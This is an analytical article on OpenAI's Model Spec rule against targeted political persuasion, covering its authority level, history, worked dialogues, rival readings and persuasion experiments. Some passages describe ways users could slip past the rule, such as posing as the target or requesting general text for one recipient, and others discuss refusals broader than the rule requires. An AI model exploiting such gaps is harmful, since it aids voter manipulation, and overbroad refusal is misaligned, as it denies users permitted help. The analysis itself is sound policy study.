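# OpenAI's Model Spec rule against targeted political persuasion

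## The Model Spec and OpenAI's other rules on political use

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes how it wants its AI models to behave, including how they should handle conflicting instructions and when they should refuse a request. It applies to ChatGPT and to the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Since February 2025 it has contained a section titled "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" (the "targeting rule"). Under this rule, a model must not help anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but it may write persuasive political material for a general audience.

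The distinction depends on whether a political message is tailored, meaning fitted to the traits of one person or group. Suppose a candidate for a town council wants a new bus route. A leaflet that argues for the route and goes to every home in town is general persuasive content. A letter to a retired woman who has given up driving, focused on her worry about missing hospital appointments, is tailored. So is a letter about the school run to the parents two doors down. Campaigns call this practice microtargeting when it relies on personal data.

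OpenAI also restricts political work through its usage policies, the terms that customers accept when they use its products. These policies are older than the targeting rule and partly overlap with it.

### The document and its chain of command

OpenAI released the first draft of the Model Spec on 8 May 2024 and has revised it several times since. According to that draft, *Model Spec* (2024), the company planned to use it as guidelines for researchers and data labelers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later ones. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier developers around the world publishing similar documents. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's post on how it writes the document, states that the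 Spec is mainly for human readers: employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, who need a text they can argue about.

At the centre of the document is the chain of command, a ranking of whose instructions prevail when they conflict. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025, every section of the Spec and every message in a conversation has one of these levels of authority:

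| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies under it | Nobody in a conversation, and not OpenAI's own system messages |
| System | The Spec, or messages that OpenAI inserts | OpenAI, through a system message |
| Developer | The customer building on the API, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can also switch off the defaults explicitly |
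| User | The person typing, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can also switch off the defaults explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Developers and users, even by implication |

Quoted text in a user's message and results from web searches or other tools have no authority by default. The model should collect every instruction that might apply and discard any that conflicts with the letter or intent of a higher-level instruction, or that a later message at the same level has replaced. It should then follow the remaining instructions.

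The Spec's rule against abusing people sits at user level, so a user can lift it by asking ChatGPT for a comic roast of himself. The targeting rule sits at root level, so neither developers nor users can lift it. If a consultancy built a letter-writing app for the bus-route campaign and told the model, in its developer message, to address each voter's private worries, the model should ignore that instruction because it conflicts with the higher-ranking targeting rule. It should also ignore the same request from a user of the app. A clever justification shouldn't change this, because OpenAI says lower-ranking content must not influence how the model interprets higher-ranking principles, even when that content is a moral or logical argument.

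The targeting rule's authority level has changed once. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February 2025, the rule was at "platform" level, then the highest, and by October it was at "root". Developers and users could not override a rule at either level, so the change affected only OpenAI. In February, the company's system messages had the same platform-level authority as the Spec's strictest sections. Because a later message can replace an earlier instruction at the same level, OpenAI could in principle have lifted the rule for a particular product by inserting a message. A system message cannot override a root-level rule, so OpenAI would have to change the published text or the detailed policies under it.

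The rule against targeted political persuasion is slightly out of place at root level. OpenAI describes root-level rules as mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the chain of command. A tailored letter about a bus route does none of these in any obvious way. The red-line principles near the start of the October 2025 version, a short list of commitments about how OpenAI will let people use its models, are a better basis for the rule. One of them rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and the erosion of participation in civic processes. The Model Spec rule addresses targeting, while the usage policies mostly address scale.

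None of this guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI calls the Spec a target and says that it usually writes the text zero to three months ahead of how its models currently behave. It gives several reasons why a model may fall short:

- Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec.
- Training can teach something inconsistent with the Spec by accident.
- No training process covers every situation that real users bring.
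- A model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then go astray in a setting it has not met before.

The last of these could happen with the targeting rule. A model might learn to refuse to write a letter when the request names a demographic group, but write it when the request only describes the reader's circumstances. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, offers some evidence of a shortfall. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored below its 79% average on avoiding political manipulation.

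### What customers may do with the output

The Spec governs what the model writes in a conversation, while the usage policies govern what customers do with OpenAI's products, including how they use the text afterwards. OpenAI enforces the usage policies against accounts and can restrict or end a customer's access.

There is a practical reason for having both sets of rules. OpenAI notes in the October 2025 Spec that some misuse, such as spam and scams, is hard to stop through model behaviour because it depends on how people use content after the model generates it. A model asked to write a bus-route leaflet usually can't tell from the conversation whether the customer will print fifty copies or send the text to forty thousand phones. Someone monitoring the account has a better chance of noticing.

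OpenAI restated its policy on political use on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The company does not accept political advertising on its platform. It prohibits customers from using its products to create or distribute campaign messaging at scale, including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the tools for what the company calls "responsible, human-directed work", such as internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation, compliance and administrative tasks.

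OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* gives the details. Much of it distinguishes between words that a person will speak and words that a system will send. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft or edit speeches, scripts and talking points for someone to deliver, suggest slogans, summarise polling and analyse the campaign's own data. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls or push notifications, run a chatbot that talks to voters, or connect the model's output to outside distribution tools. The restrictions apply to all users, including those who don't work for a campaign, and cover both implied and explicit advocacy.

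Two of the prohibitions in the article come close to the targeting rule. OpenAI forbids campaigns from using its tools to tailor messages to individual recipients or segments of the electorate and then sending them out, even if a staff member reads each one first. It also forbids using the tools to work out which voter, donor or audience should receive which message, a part of microtargeting that involves no writing.

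OpenAI doesn't specify how many messages count as "scaled". It suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging or automates its distribution. As a definition, this is a little circular because it repeats the word "scaled", but it emphasizes automation more than the number of messages.

The town council campaign shows how the two sets of rules differ. If it has ChatGPT write one general text message in favour of its candidate and automatically sends it to every phone in town, the Spec allows the text, but the mailing breaks the usage policies. If a single supporter asks for a letter that plays on his elderly neighbour's fears to win her vote, the model should refuse under the targeting rule. The campaigning ban probably does not apply, because one private letter is hard to call scaled. A batch of letters, each built around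 the recipient's own anxieties, breaks both the targeting rule and the campaigning ban.

### From a condition of use to a rule for the model

OpenAI's usage policies addressed demographic targeting before the Model Spec did. Early versions prohibited all political uses and listed fundraising emails as an example, according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Engadget's August 2023 article *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that OpenAI narrowed the ban that March. It lists what remained prohibited: campaign materials in high volumes, materials aimed at specific demographics, campaign chatbots, and political advocacy or lobbying, with an exception for grassroots advocacy campaigns. The forum post differs slightly on the volume clause, saying OpenAI added it after the New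 York Times contacted the company. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the newspaper that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow".

By April 2024, OpenAI had removed the exception. Its *Usage policies* banned political campaigning and lobbying in general, "including generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". In a statement on that year's elections, OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and that it would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more.

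A usage rule does not by itself make a model refuse requests that break it. Engadget reported that The Washington Post easily got ChatGPT to break the 2023 rules. The Mozilla Foundation later used an ordinary paid subscription to produce personalised campaign ads in about five minutes.

The first draft of the Model Spec, published in May 2024, did not close this gap. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists the draft's six rules, which concern the chain of command, compliance with law, information hazards such as instructions for weapons, the rights of creators, personal privacy, and content unsuitable for a workplace. None of them covers political targeting, and the rest of the draft does not address it either.

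The draft did contain a default headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which the model should "inform, not influence". OpenAI's example was a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model should mention the scientific consensus and, if the user persists, reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade.

This default differs from the later targeting rule in two ways. First, a developer or user could override it, whereas the draft's six rules were fixed. Second, it concerned the model's influence on the person it was talking to and did not cover helping a user persuade somebody else. The draft generally favoured giving that help. The model should generally present a case from any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked, and OpenAI's examples included an argument for having at least four children and one for why some of Stalin's supporters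 thought him a good leader. The draft placed no limit on fitting such an argument to a particular reader. A campaign that asked in mid-2024 for the letter to the retired woman would have broken the usage policies, but the published Spec contained no specific reason for the model to decline.

The targeting rule dates from the 12 February 2025 version of the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, listed it among the platform-level rules in his review of that version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A change in the document's purpose may help to explain the timing. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), that the "Stay in bounds" section was now meant to cover every reason it wanted its models to refuse a request. The first draft contained no such claim. For the new list to be complete, OpenAI had to include any refusal it wanted on political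 targeting.

OpenAI then shortened its usage policies. The line on politics in *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, lists campaigning, lobbying, election interference and demobilization (discouraging people from voting), but no longer includes the phrase about specific demographics. Of the usage policies and the Model Spec, only the Model Spec now addressed demographic targeting by name. The help article on campaigning covers similar ground again by banning segmented messages.

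OpenAI most recently revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that it reorganised the document around underlying values because more capable models need to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command, which ranks instructions, fundamentally unchanged and the red-line principles entirely unchanged. The Spec also remains the only source of root-level instructions, so developers and users still cannot write or lift them.

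## What the rule forbids and what it allows

OpenAI forbids its models to provide advice, instructions or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". It permits political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", so long as it does not exploit what is distinctive about one person or group "for manipulative purposes". This is the rule as published on 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since then.

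OpenAI gives three sample requests that a model should turn down. One user asks how to turn Indian voters against the current administration. Another wants a campaign advert that plays on American Gen Z's fears about the Chinese Communist Party. The third wants a letter that will persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The first user asks only for strategy, so a model can break the rule by telling a campaign which worries to raise with which group, even if it writes nothing for voters to read.

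The Spec's list of definitions covers terms such as "token" and "developer", but not "manipulate", "political views" or "demographic group". Readers have to infer what these mean from the examples. Gen Z is clearly a demographic group, but it is less clear whether undecided voters or riders of a particular bus route count as one.

### OpenAI's four worked cases

Four short example dialogues appear after the rule. OpenAI explains in its post on how it writes the Spec that such examples usually pair an approved answer with a rejected one, often for a hard request near a decision boundary.

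The rule clearly allows untargeted partisan writing. In the easiest case, a user asks for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in the coming election, and the model writes one that sets out the candidate's accomplishments and the reasons to vote for them. OpenAI labels the speech a general, untargeted endorsement and lists no rejected answer.

In another dialogue, a user wants a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities so that John will stop supporting the mayor. In the rejected answer, the assistant starts coaching him, first suggesting that he bring up John's personal doubts. In the approved answer, the assistant says it can't write messaging that targets a specific person or exploits their insecurities, but offers to draft a persuasive letter against the mayor that isn't personally targeted.

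In the case about Great Britain, a user asks for social media posts that will stir anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds by emphasising their economic anxieties. OpenAI rejects an answer that supplies ten such posts. The approved answer declines to influence a specific demographic group's political views and offers posts about personal finance and the UK economy for a broad audience. That offer is more cautious than the rule requires. The rule would also allow posts that attack the government's economic record if they were addressed to a general audience, and a user who knew this could ask for them.

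The hardest case involves a 41-year-old man with two young daughters and a special interest in how AI will shape his country over the next four years. He is thinking of voting for Candidate X, wants to test his beliefs, and asks the model to change his view. OpenAI rejects a bare refusal, which it calls unhelpful and in conflict with the chain of command. It also rejects a response that begins to argue that Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy, even though he asked for this kind of argument.

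In the approved answer, the model tells him that it can't engage in tailored political persuasion. It then offers neutral information suited to his interests, suggesting things to look at when he considers AI policy and others that might interest a parent of young daughters. Last, it reports that supporters of Candidate Y say X is unqualified to lead the country, a general argument that isn't tailored to him.

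OpenAI's reason is that the model cannot tell who is typing. A campaign volunteer trying to win over a man who fits this description could write the man's profile in the first person, ask the model to change "my" view, and paste the answer into an email. If the model argued from the profile, anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. So the honest father gets less than he asked for, because the model gives him the same answer it would give an impostor.

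This closes the loophole only partly. The impostor still receives neutral material on the topics most likely to interest his target. He can also drop the pretence, ask for a persuasive speech against Candidate X's record on AI without mentioning a reader, and send it to the one man he has in mind. The permission covers that request. Because the model can apply the rule only to what the user discloses or what it can infer, a user who doesn't mention the recipient will often get the text.

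The father's request also relates to a neighbouring section of the Spec, "Don't have an agenda", where OpenAI sends readers for its principles on general persuasiveness. That section covers the model trying to sway the person it is talking to, whereas the targeting rule mostly covers a user trying to sway somebody else. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a line from the February 2025 Spec: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". The line is consistent with OpenAI's rejection of the bare refusal, because refusing whenever a voter asked to hear the other side could affect his vote too.

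### Whether targeting alone breaks the rule

The rule has two plausible readings. On the exploitation reading, a message breaks the rule only if it exploits a weakness or peculiarity of the reader. On the targeting reading, a message breaks the rule if the user wants to shift the political views of an identified person or group, even if the argument is fair.

The wording favours the exploitation reading. "Manipulation" appears in the section's title, "manipulate" in the prohibition, and "for manipulative purposes" in the condition on the permission. In ordinary English, manipulating someone means more than persuading them. A doctor who tells an asthmatic patient what a clean-air bill would do for her lungs has tailored a political argument to her, but few people would say he has manipulated her. The exploitation reading also fits OpenAI's policy of imposing root-level rules only where it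 believes they are necessary.

The examples suggest that the rule forbids targeted persuasion even when it isn't manipulative. Neither the question about Indian voters nor the request for a letter to Black men mentions fear, deceit or weakness. Only the Gen Z advert involves exploiting its audience. In the dialogue about John, the approved answer declines messaging that targets a specific person or exploits their insecurities, which suggests that either is enough for a refusal. In the dialogue about Great Britain, the model declines to "influence" a group, a much weaker word than "manipulate". In the father's case, OpenAI rejects an answer that makes an ordinary argument on a subject he raised himself.

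OpenAI's explanatory note supports the targeting reading too. The company writes that it is taking a cautious approach as its models become more persuasive, and restricting help with "strategies and messaging targeted at specific audiences". It does not limit the restriction to manipulative messaging. It gives individuals and demographic groups only as examples of such audiences, so the bus passengers might count after all.

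How much weight the note deserves is debatable. OpenAI distinguishes commentary in the Spec from direct instructions to the model, and the note reads as commentary. But OpenAI wants its models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and the note is the clearest statement of intent available. On balance, the targeting reading better describes what OpenAI wants, though someone who read only the prohibition could reasonably conclude the opposite.

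The Indian-voters example complicates both readings. If OpenAI means voters in India, the "demographic group" is an entire national electorate, which is hard to tell apart from the broad audience OpenAI permits. The speech for Candidate X is also meant for some electorate, though the user doesn't say which. If OpenAI means voters of Indian descent in another country, the example is ordinary ethnic targeting.

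The requests about John and Great Britain do little to settle which reading is right, because each combines a target with an exploited weakness, so both readings lead to a refusal. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added to the Spec in October 2026 have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A more useful dialogue would feature a courteous, accurate letter to one person, such as the letter about hospital appointments to the retired woman who has given up driving. If it truthfully explains that the new bus stops outside the hospital, the exploitation reading allows it but the targeting reading does not.

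### Text that the user supplies

The rule may have an exception for content that the user provides, because OpenAI places it under "restricted content", alongside the Spec's sections on hazardous information, creators' rights and privacy. A model must not generate restricted content, but it may transform restricted content from the user, for instance by translating it, summarising it or correcting its grammar. OpenAI reasons that this adds minimal risk because the user already has the text, and that many other tools can do the same job.

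On that basis, a model could probably translate a targeted letter. If a user pastes in an English letter that plays on John's insecurities and asks for it in Polish, the content is the user's own, and a faithful translation adds no new manipulation. OpenAI does say elsewhere that disallowed content "in another language" is still disallowed, but that clause is about attempts to disguise such content. It stops a user from getting a new letter about John by asking for it in Polish.

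Still, the reasoning behind the exception is weaker for political letters than for OpenAI's own examples, in which the model translates a question about buying cannabis into German and extracts names and phone numbers from an alumni directory. Neither text is meant to persuade anyone. If John reads only Polish, the English letter can't affect his vote until somebody translates it, so the translation may account for most of the harm.

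The exception does not let the model add restricted material of its own. The model may correct the spelling in the letter to John, but it should not make the passage about his insecurities more cutting. A user also cannot paste in the town-wide leaflet about the bus route and have the model tailor it to the retired woman's worries, because the leaflet was general content and the tailoring would come from the model.

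OpenAI also states that restricted content has no exception for good causes, including research. The model should therefore refuse if a civics teacher asks it to write a political advert that plays on Gen Z's fears, even if she wants her pupils to critique it. She could paste in a real advert and have the model analyse it. She could also get an example of extremist propaganda, because OpenAI permits factual and critical discussion of extremism in education and includes a dialogue in which the model quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s. Quoting an old leaflet is safer than composing a new advert, which may justify some of the difference. But OpenAI does not explain why the model should not write a political advert as a teaching example, and this restriction may be a side effect of placing the rule under restricted content.

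### Three hypothetical cases

None of the following cases comes from OpenAI. They show how much depends on the choice of reading.

**A pensions op-ed for retirees.** A pensioners' association asks the model to write an article for its magazine urging readers to oppose a freeze in the state pension. On the exploitation reading, the model should write the article if it sticks to honest arguments, such as how much a typical reader would lose over five years, but should decline to invent a threat to readers' homes to frighten them. On the targeting reading, it should decline even if the argument is honest, because retirees are a demographic group and the article is meant to change their political views. It could offer to write an op-ed on the freeze for a general newspaper instead.

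The two articles might be nearly identical, because pensions interest retired people and a good general article would explain what the freeze means for them. The association could publish the general version in its magazine unchanged. In this case, the targeting reading would inconvenience users who state their audience openly but would do little to stop anyone else.

A charity wants a Spanish-language leaflet that gives the polling date, explains how to register and encourages people to vote, without naming any party or issue. Both readings probably allow this, because the leaflet is meant to get people to vote, not to change their opinions of the candidates. Spanish speakers in an English-speaking town are an identifiable group, but the leaflet is in Spanish mainly so that they can read it.

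The answer changes if the charity asks for a leaflet telling Latino families that they must vote to stop Candidate X. On the targeting reading, the model should refuse, because the leaflet argues against a candidate to an ethnic group. On the exploitation reading, the model could write the leaflet if it fairly summarized the candidate's housing policy, but not if it falsely hinted that voters' relatives might face deportation.

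A council candidate pastes in the speech she gives at every meeting and asks for a Polish translation. Both readings allow this, and the model doesn't need the exception for transforming restricted content, because the speech was never restricted. If she then asks the model to tailor the speech by adding passages about the worries of Polish parents, the targeting reading forbids it. The exploitation reading forbids it only if the passages use those worries to manipulate the parents.

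If her original speech contained such passages, the model could translate them under the exception. So on the targeting reading, the model may translate a tailored paragraph into Polish if the candidate wrote it herself, but may not compose the same paragraph for her. This is consistent with OpenAI's reasoning about text the user already has, and it also favours campaigns with a capable writer on staff.

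### Changes between versions

Between February and October 2025, OpenAI changed the rule in four places:

| | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority level | Platform | Root |
| What the model may write | "General persuasive political content", including content for or against a politician, party or campaign | Political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", on any political topic or subject |
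| Approved answer on John's letter | A bare refusal | A refusal with a reason, and the offer of a letter that isn't personally targeted |
| Approved answer on the posts for young people in Great Britain | A bare refusal | A refusal with a reason, and the offer of posts on personal finance and the economy for a broad audience |

OpenAI left the prohibition, the three sample requests, the explanatory note, and the dialogues about Candidate X and the father in place.

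The new permission is clearer about topics. The February wording mentioned politicians, parties and campaigns, so a cautious model might have treated abortion or immigration differently. Since October 2025 the topic has not mattered. The new wording also makes the audience central to the test, and the word "unspecified" means that when the user names no reader, a model can write the text without asking who will receive it. That makes the rule easy to apply, but a user can still request a general speech and use it on one particular person.

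In February, the refusals to write John's letter and the posts for Great Britain included no reasons, so they didn't show whether the problem was the target or the exploitation. By October, OpenAI had improved their tone and added reasons that refer to targeting a person and influencing a group. These reasons strengthened the case for reading the rule as a ban on targeting, although OpenAI hadn't changed the prohibition itself.

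OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that on 12 September 2025 the company renamed the platform level "root" and adopted "safe completion", a style of refusal intended to be more helpful and more open about where the limits are. The new style affected much more than politics. In the section on hateful content, a model that had flatly refused to help taunt a gay classmate now offers to suggest jokes that put nobody down. The notes for 27 October 2025 mostly concern mental health and emotional reliance on the model, so the new permission on political content may also date from September. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company had by then surveyed over 1,000 people about the Spec.

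OpenAI's notes on the next two revisions, of 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, mention small edits elsewhere in the document but no change to the targeting rule. Evidence about the version of 29 October 2026 is less direct. Mowshowitz found it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. He noted that when OpenAI explains what root-level rules are for, it now says less about physical harm and more about exposing private information and breaking the law. The emphasis on privacy suits the targeting rule a little better, since campaigns often use personal data to tailor their messages. OpenAI also added that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the work. A model acting as an agent could not, for example, have a second agent write the letter to John.

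Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The targeting rule used to begin "The assistant must not", so its opening words have probably changed even if OpenAI kept the rest. Constantin adds that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, which is consistent with writing the speech for Candidate X. None of this shows whether OpenAI kept the prohibition, its root level and its four dialogues when it reorganised the rules, and the text of 27 October 2025 may no longer be in force.

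## Why OpenAI restricts targeting, and what persuasion experiments show

In a note beneath the targeting rule, OpenAI explains that it is cautious about its models' growing persuasiveness and wants to foster intellectual freedom in political discourse while protecting "the integrity of civic conversations". It adds that the models still engage with most political content and that it is looking for ways to allow more.

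The rule is so narrow mostly because of OpenAI's commitment to intellectual freedom. OpenAI introduced it in the February 2025 version of the Spec, which it presented as a commitment to let people "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". A model that refused all political advocacy couldn't help a council candidate write a speech about her bus route. A model that argued for some causes and not others might be worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI companies could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models will defend. OpenAI mostly avoids that problem by allowing general persuasion on any political topic.

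The argument from persuasive power is harder to follow. A more persuasive model will write both a better speech for Candidate X and a better letter to John, yet OpenAI allows the speech. Growing persuasiveness is a reason to restrict targeting in particular only if tailoring a message to its reader makes it much more persuasive, or if targeted persuasion is objectionable even when the tailoring adds little. OpenAI doesn't say in the note which of these it believes.

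OpenAI's red-line principles point towards the second reason. OpenAI begins the principle against "targeted or scaled" manipulation by saying that humanity should control how AI is used, and there it also rules out uses that undermine human autonomy. On this view, manipulating a voter is wrong because it interferes with her control over her own decisions, whether or not it works better than an honest leaflet. According to Mowshowitz's comparison, OpenAI kept the red lines in October 2026, so this reason still applies even if the company has rewritten the note.

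### The end of pre-release persuasion tests

Two months after publishing the targeting rule, OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion risks before releasing them. It made the change in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it checks new models for potentially catastrophic dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion and manipulation through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people used its models after release (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

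Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems began to approach it. An anonymous AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI thought the change was reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clearly defined risk than weapons or cyberattacks.

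He has a point, since the harm a persuasive model does depends heavily on who uses it and how many people they reach, and laboratory tests can't determine either. But OpenAI still justifies the targeting rule by its models' growing persuasiveness. Without routine tests before release, it has less evidence for deciding when to tighten or relax the rule.

Monitoring can catch some things that a rule for the model would miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts, then found a website full of copied and misattributed academic work, an index favorable to Russia, and efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. A request to write one such post might have looked like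 general political content, because the deception lay in who was behind it. OpenAI thinks the campaign reached fairly small audiences.

### How much tailoring adds

People worried about tailored political messages before chatbots existed. Many first heard of microtargeting through claims about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's work on Britain's EU referendum and the US presidential election in 2016. Researchers still disagree about whether tailoring by AI makes political messages more persuasive. Some stress its outsized power, while others find that it has little or no effect.

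*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger test than the earlier ones. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 AI models, and then rated it again. The model's task was to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between these people's average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

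They tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party affiliation.
- They had a second model use all this information to pick, from a batch of possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that participant.

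Conversations without personalisation moved people by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. So tailoring did help, but it made the conversation only about 5% more persuasive. Other changes did more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
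| Training a model with ten times as much computing power (predicted) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

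Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments. If the bus route's low cost persuades pensioners and parents about equally, a campaign gains little by choosing who hears about it. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories on which such differences are small. The number of checkable factual claims the model made mattered more. Each extra claim was consistently correlated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion, so the whole gain from personalisation was roughly what one or two more claims would predict. Surprisingly, two strategies that depend on understanding the listener did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which argues from the audience's own values, and deep canvassing, which involves a long and sympathetic exchange of experiences.

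The effect of tailoring may be larger than 0.43 points. In a conversation, a model can adapt to what a person tells it, so the experiments measured only what knowing about her in advance added to that. A letter can't adapt this way, so advance knowledge might matter more for the letters and adverts that OpenAI uses as examples. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument. Deep conversations had no advantage either, which conflicts with the large experiments and suggests that the results depend a good deal on the setting.

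The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and doubt that many people would sustain such demanding conversations elsewhere. This limits what the experiments show about persuasion in a real campaign, with or without tailoring.

### How persuasive models have become

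OpenAI's other premise, that its models are becoming more persuasive, has stronger support. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models from several companies with human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them in advance, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

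AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points on the same kind of 100-point scale, and the canvassers by 5.9. When 43 of the debaters returned after practicing for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser by about 7 pence.

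AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it can produce. When the researchers limited AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference, because participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

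There was little evidence that attention to the individual would have made the human persuaders more effective. In most of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but it agrees with the earlier result on moral reframing.

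The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that for mass persuasion, how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is each time. A single chat months before an election probably won't decide many votes, but weekly conversations with a chatbot might.

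### Tailoring to a million people

Suppose a referendum campaign has AI hold one conversation with each of a million voters. At the 2025 averages, average support would rise by 8.5 points without tailoring and by 8.93 points with it.

Turning this into votes takes some assumptions, because a point on an agreement scale isn't a percentage of voters converted. We assume the voters are spread evenly along the scale from 0 to 100, everyone moves by the average amount, and anyone above 50 votes yes. Each point then holds 10,000 voters. The untailored conversations would add 85,000 yes votes, and tailoring would add another 4,300 (confidence interval 2,200 to 6,400).

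An extra 4,300 votes could settle a close referendum, and Hackenburg and colleagues note more generally that small effects can matter at scale. But the campaign could get the same gain by holding the untailored conversation with about 51,000 more people, which might well be easier than collecting personal data on a million. And if the part of the effect due to tailoring faded as fast as AI's overall effect did in the 2026 experiments, only about 600 of the extra votes would remain after five to ten months.

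This example favors the campaign by assuming that a million people will each spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot. It is also little help in estimating the effect of a million tailored letters, because the experiments didn't measure what personal data adds to a message that people only read.

### Whether the rule restricts the wrong thing

If tailoring adds so little, OpenAI may have restricted one of the weakest ways of making AI persuasive and left stronger ones unrestricted. The targeting rule still allows a model to write the most persuasive general case for a candidate, full of factual claims, but at least on the targeting reading, it forbids an honest article for the pensioners' association that names its readers. The rule also doesn't address accuracy, which looks like the more serious problem. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that in the most persuasive combinations of model,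 prompt and training, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

One reply is that an average can hide strong effects on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of participants by an extra 20 points and did nothing to the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost what the researchers found. Those few might be the lonely or frightened people a manipulator would look for. The experiments also personalised conversations using political attitudes and ordinary demographic facts, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a letter written around John's private insecurities. The researchers concluded that people differ only slightly in what persuades them, which counts against this reply. But they studied arguments about policy, and their conclusion may not apply to appeals to fear or shame.

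Even if the reply is right, it supports only part of the rule. It is a reason to refuse to write John's letter, but not to refuse to tell the retired woman, truthfully, that the new bus stops outside her hospital. So it fits the exploitation reading much better than the targeting reading that OpenAI seems to prefer.

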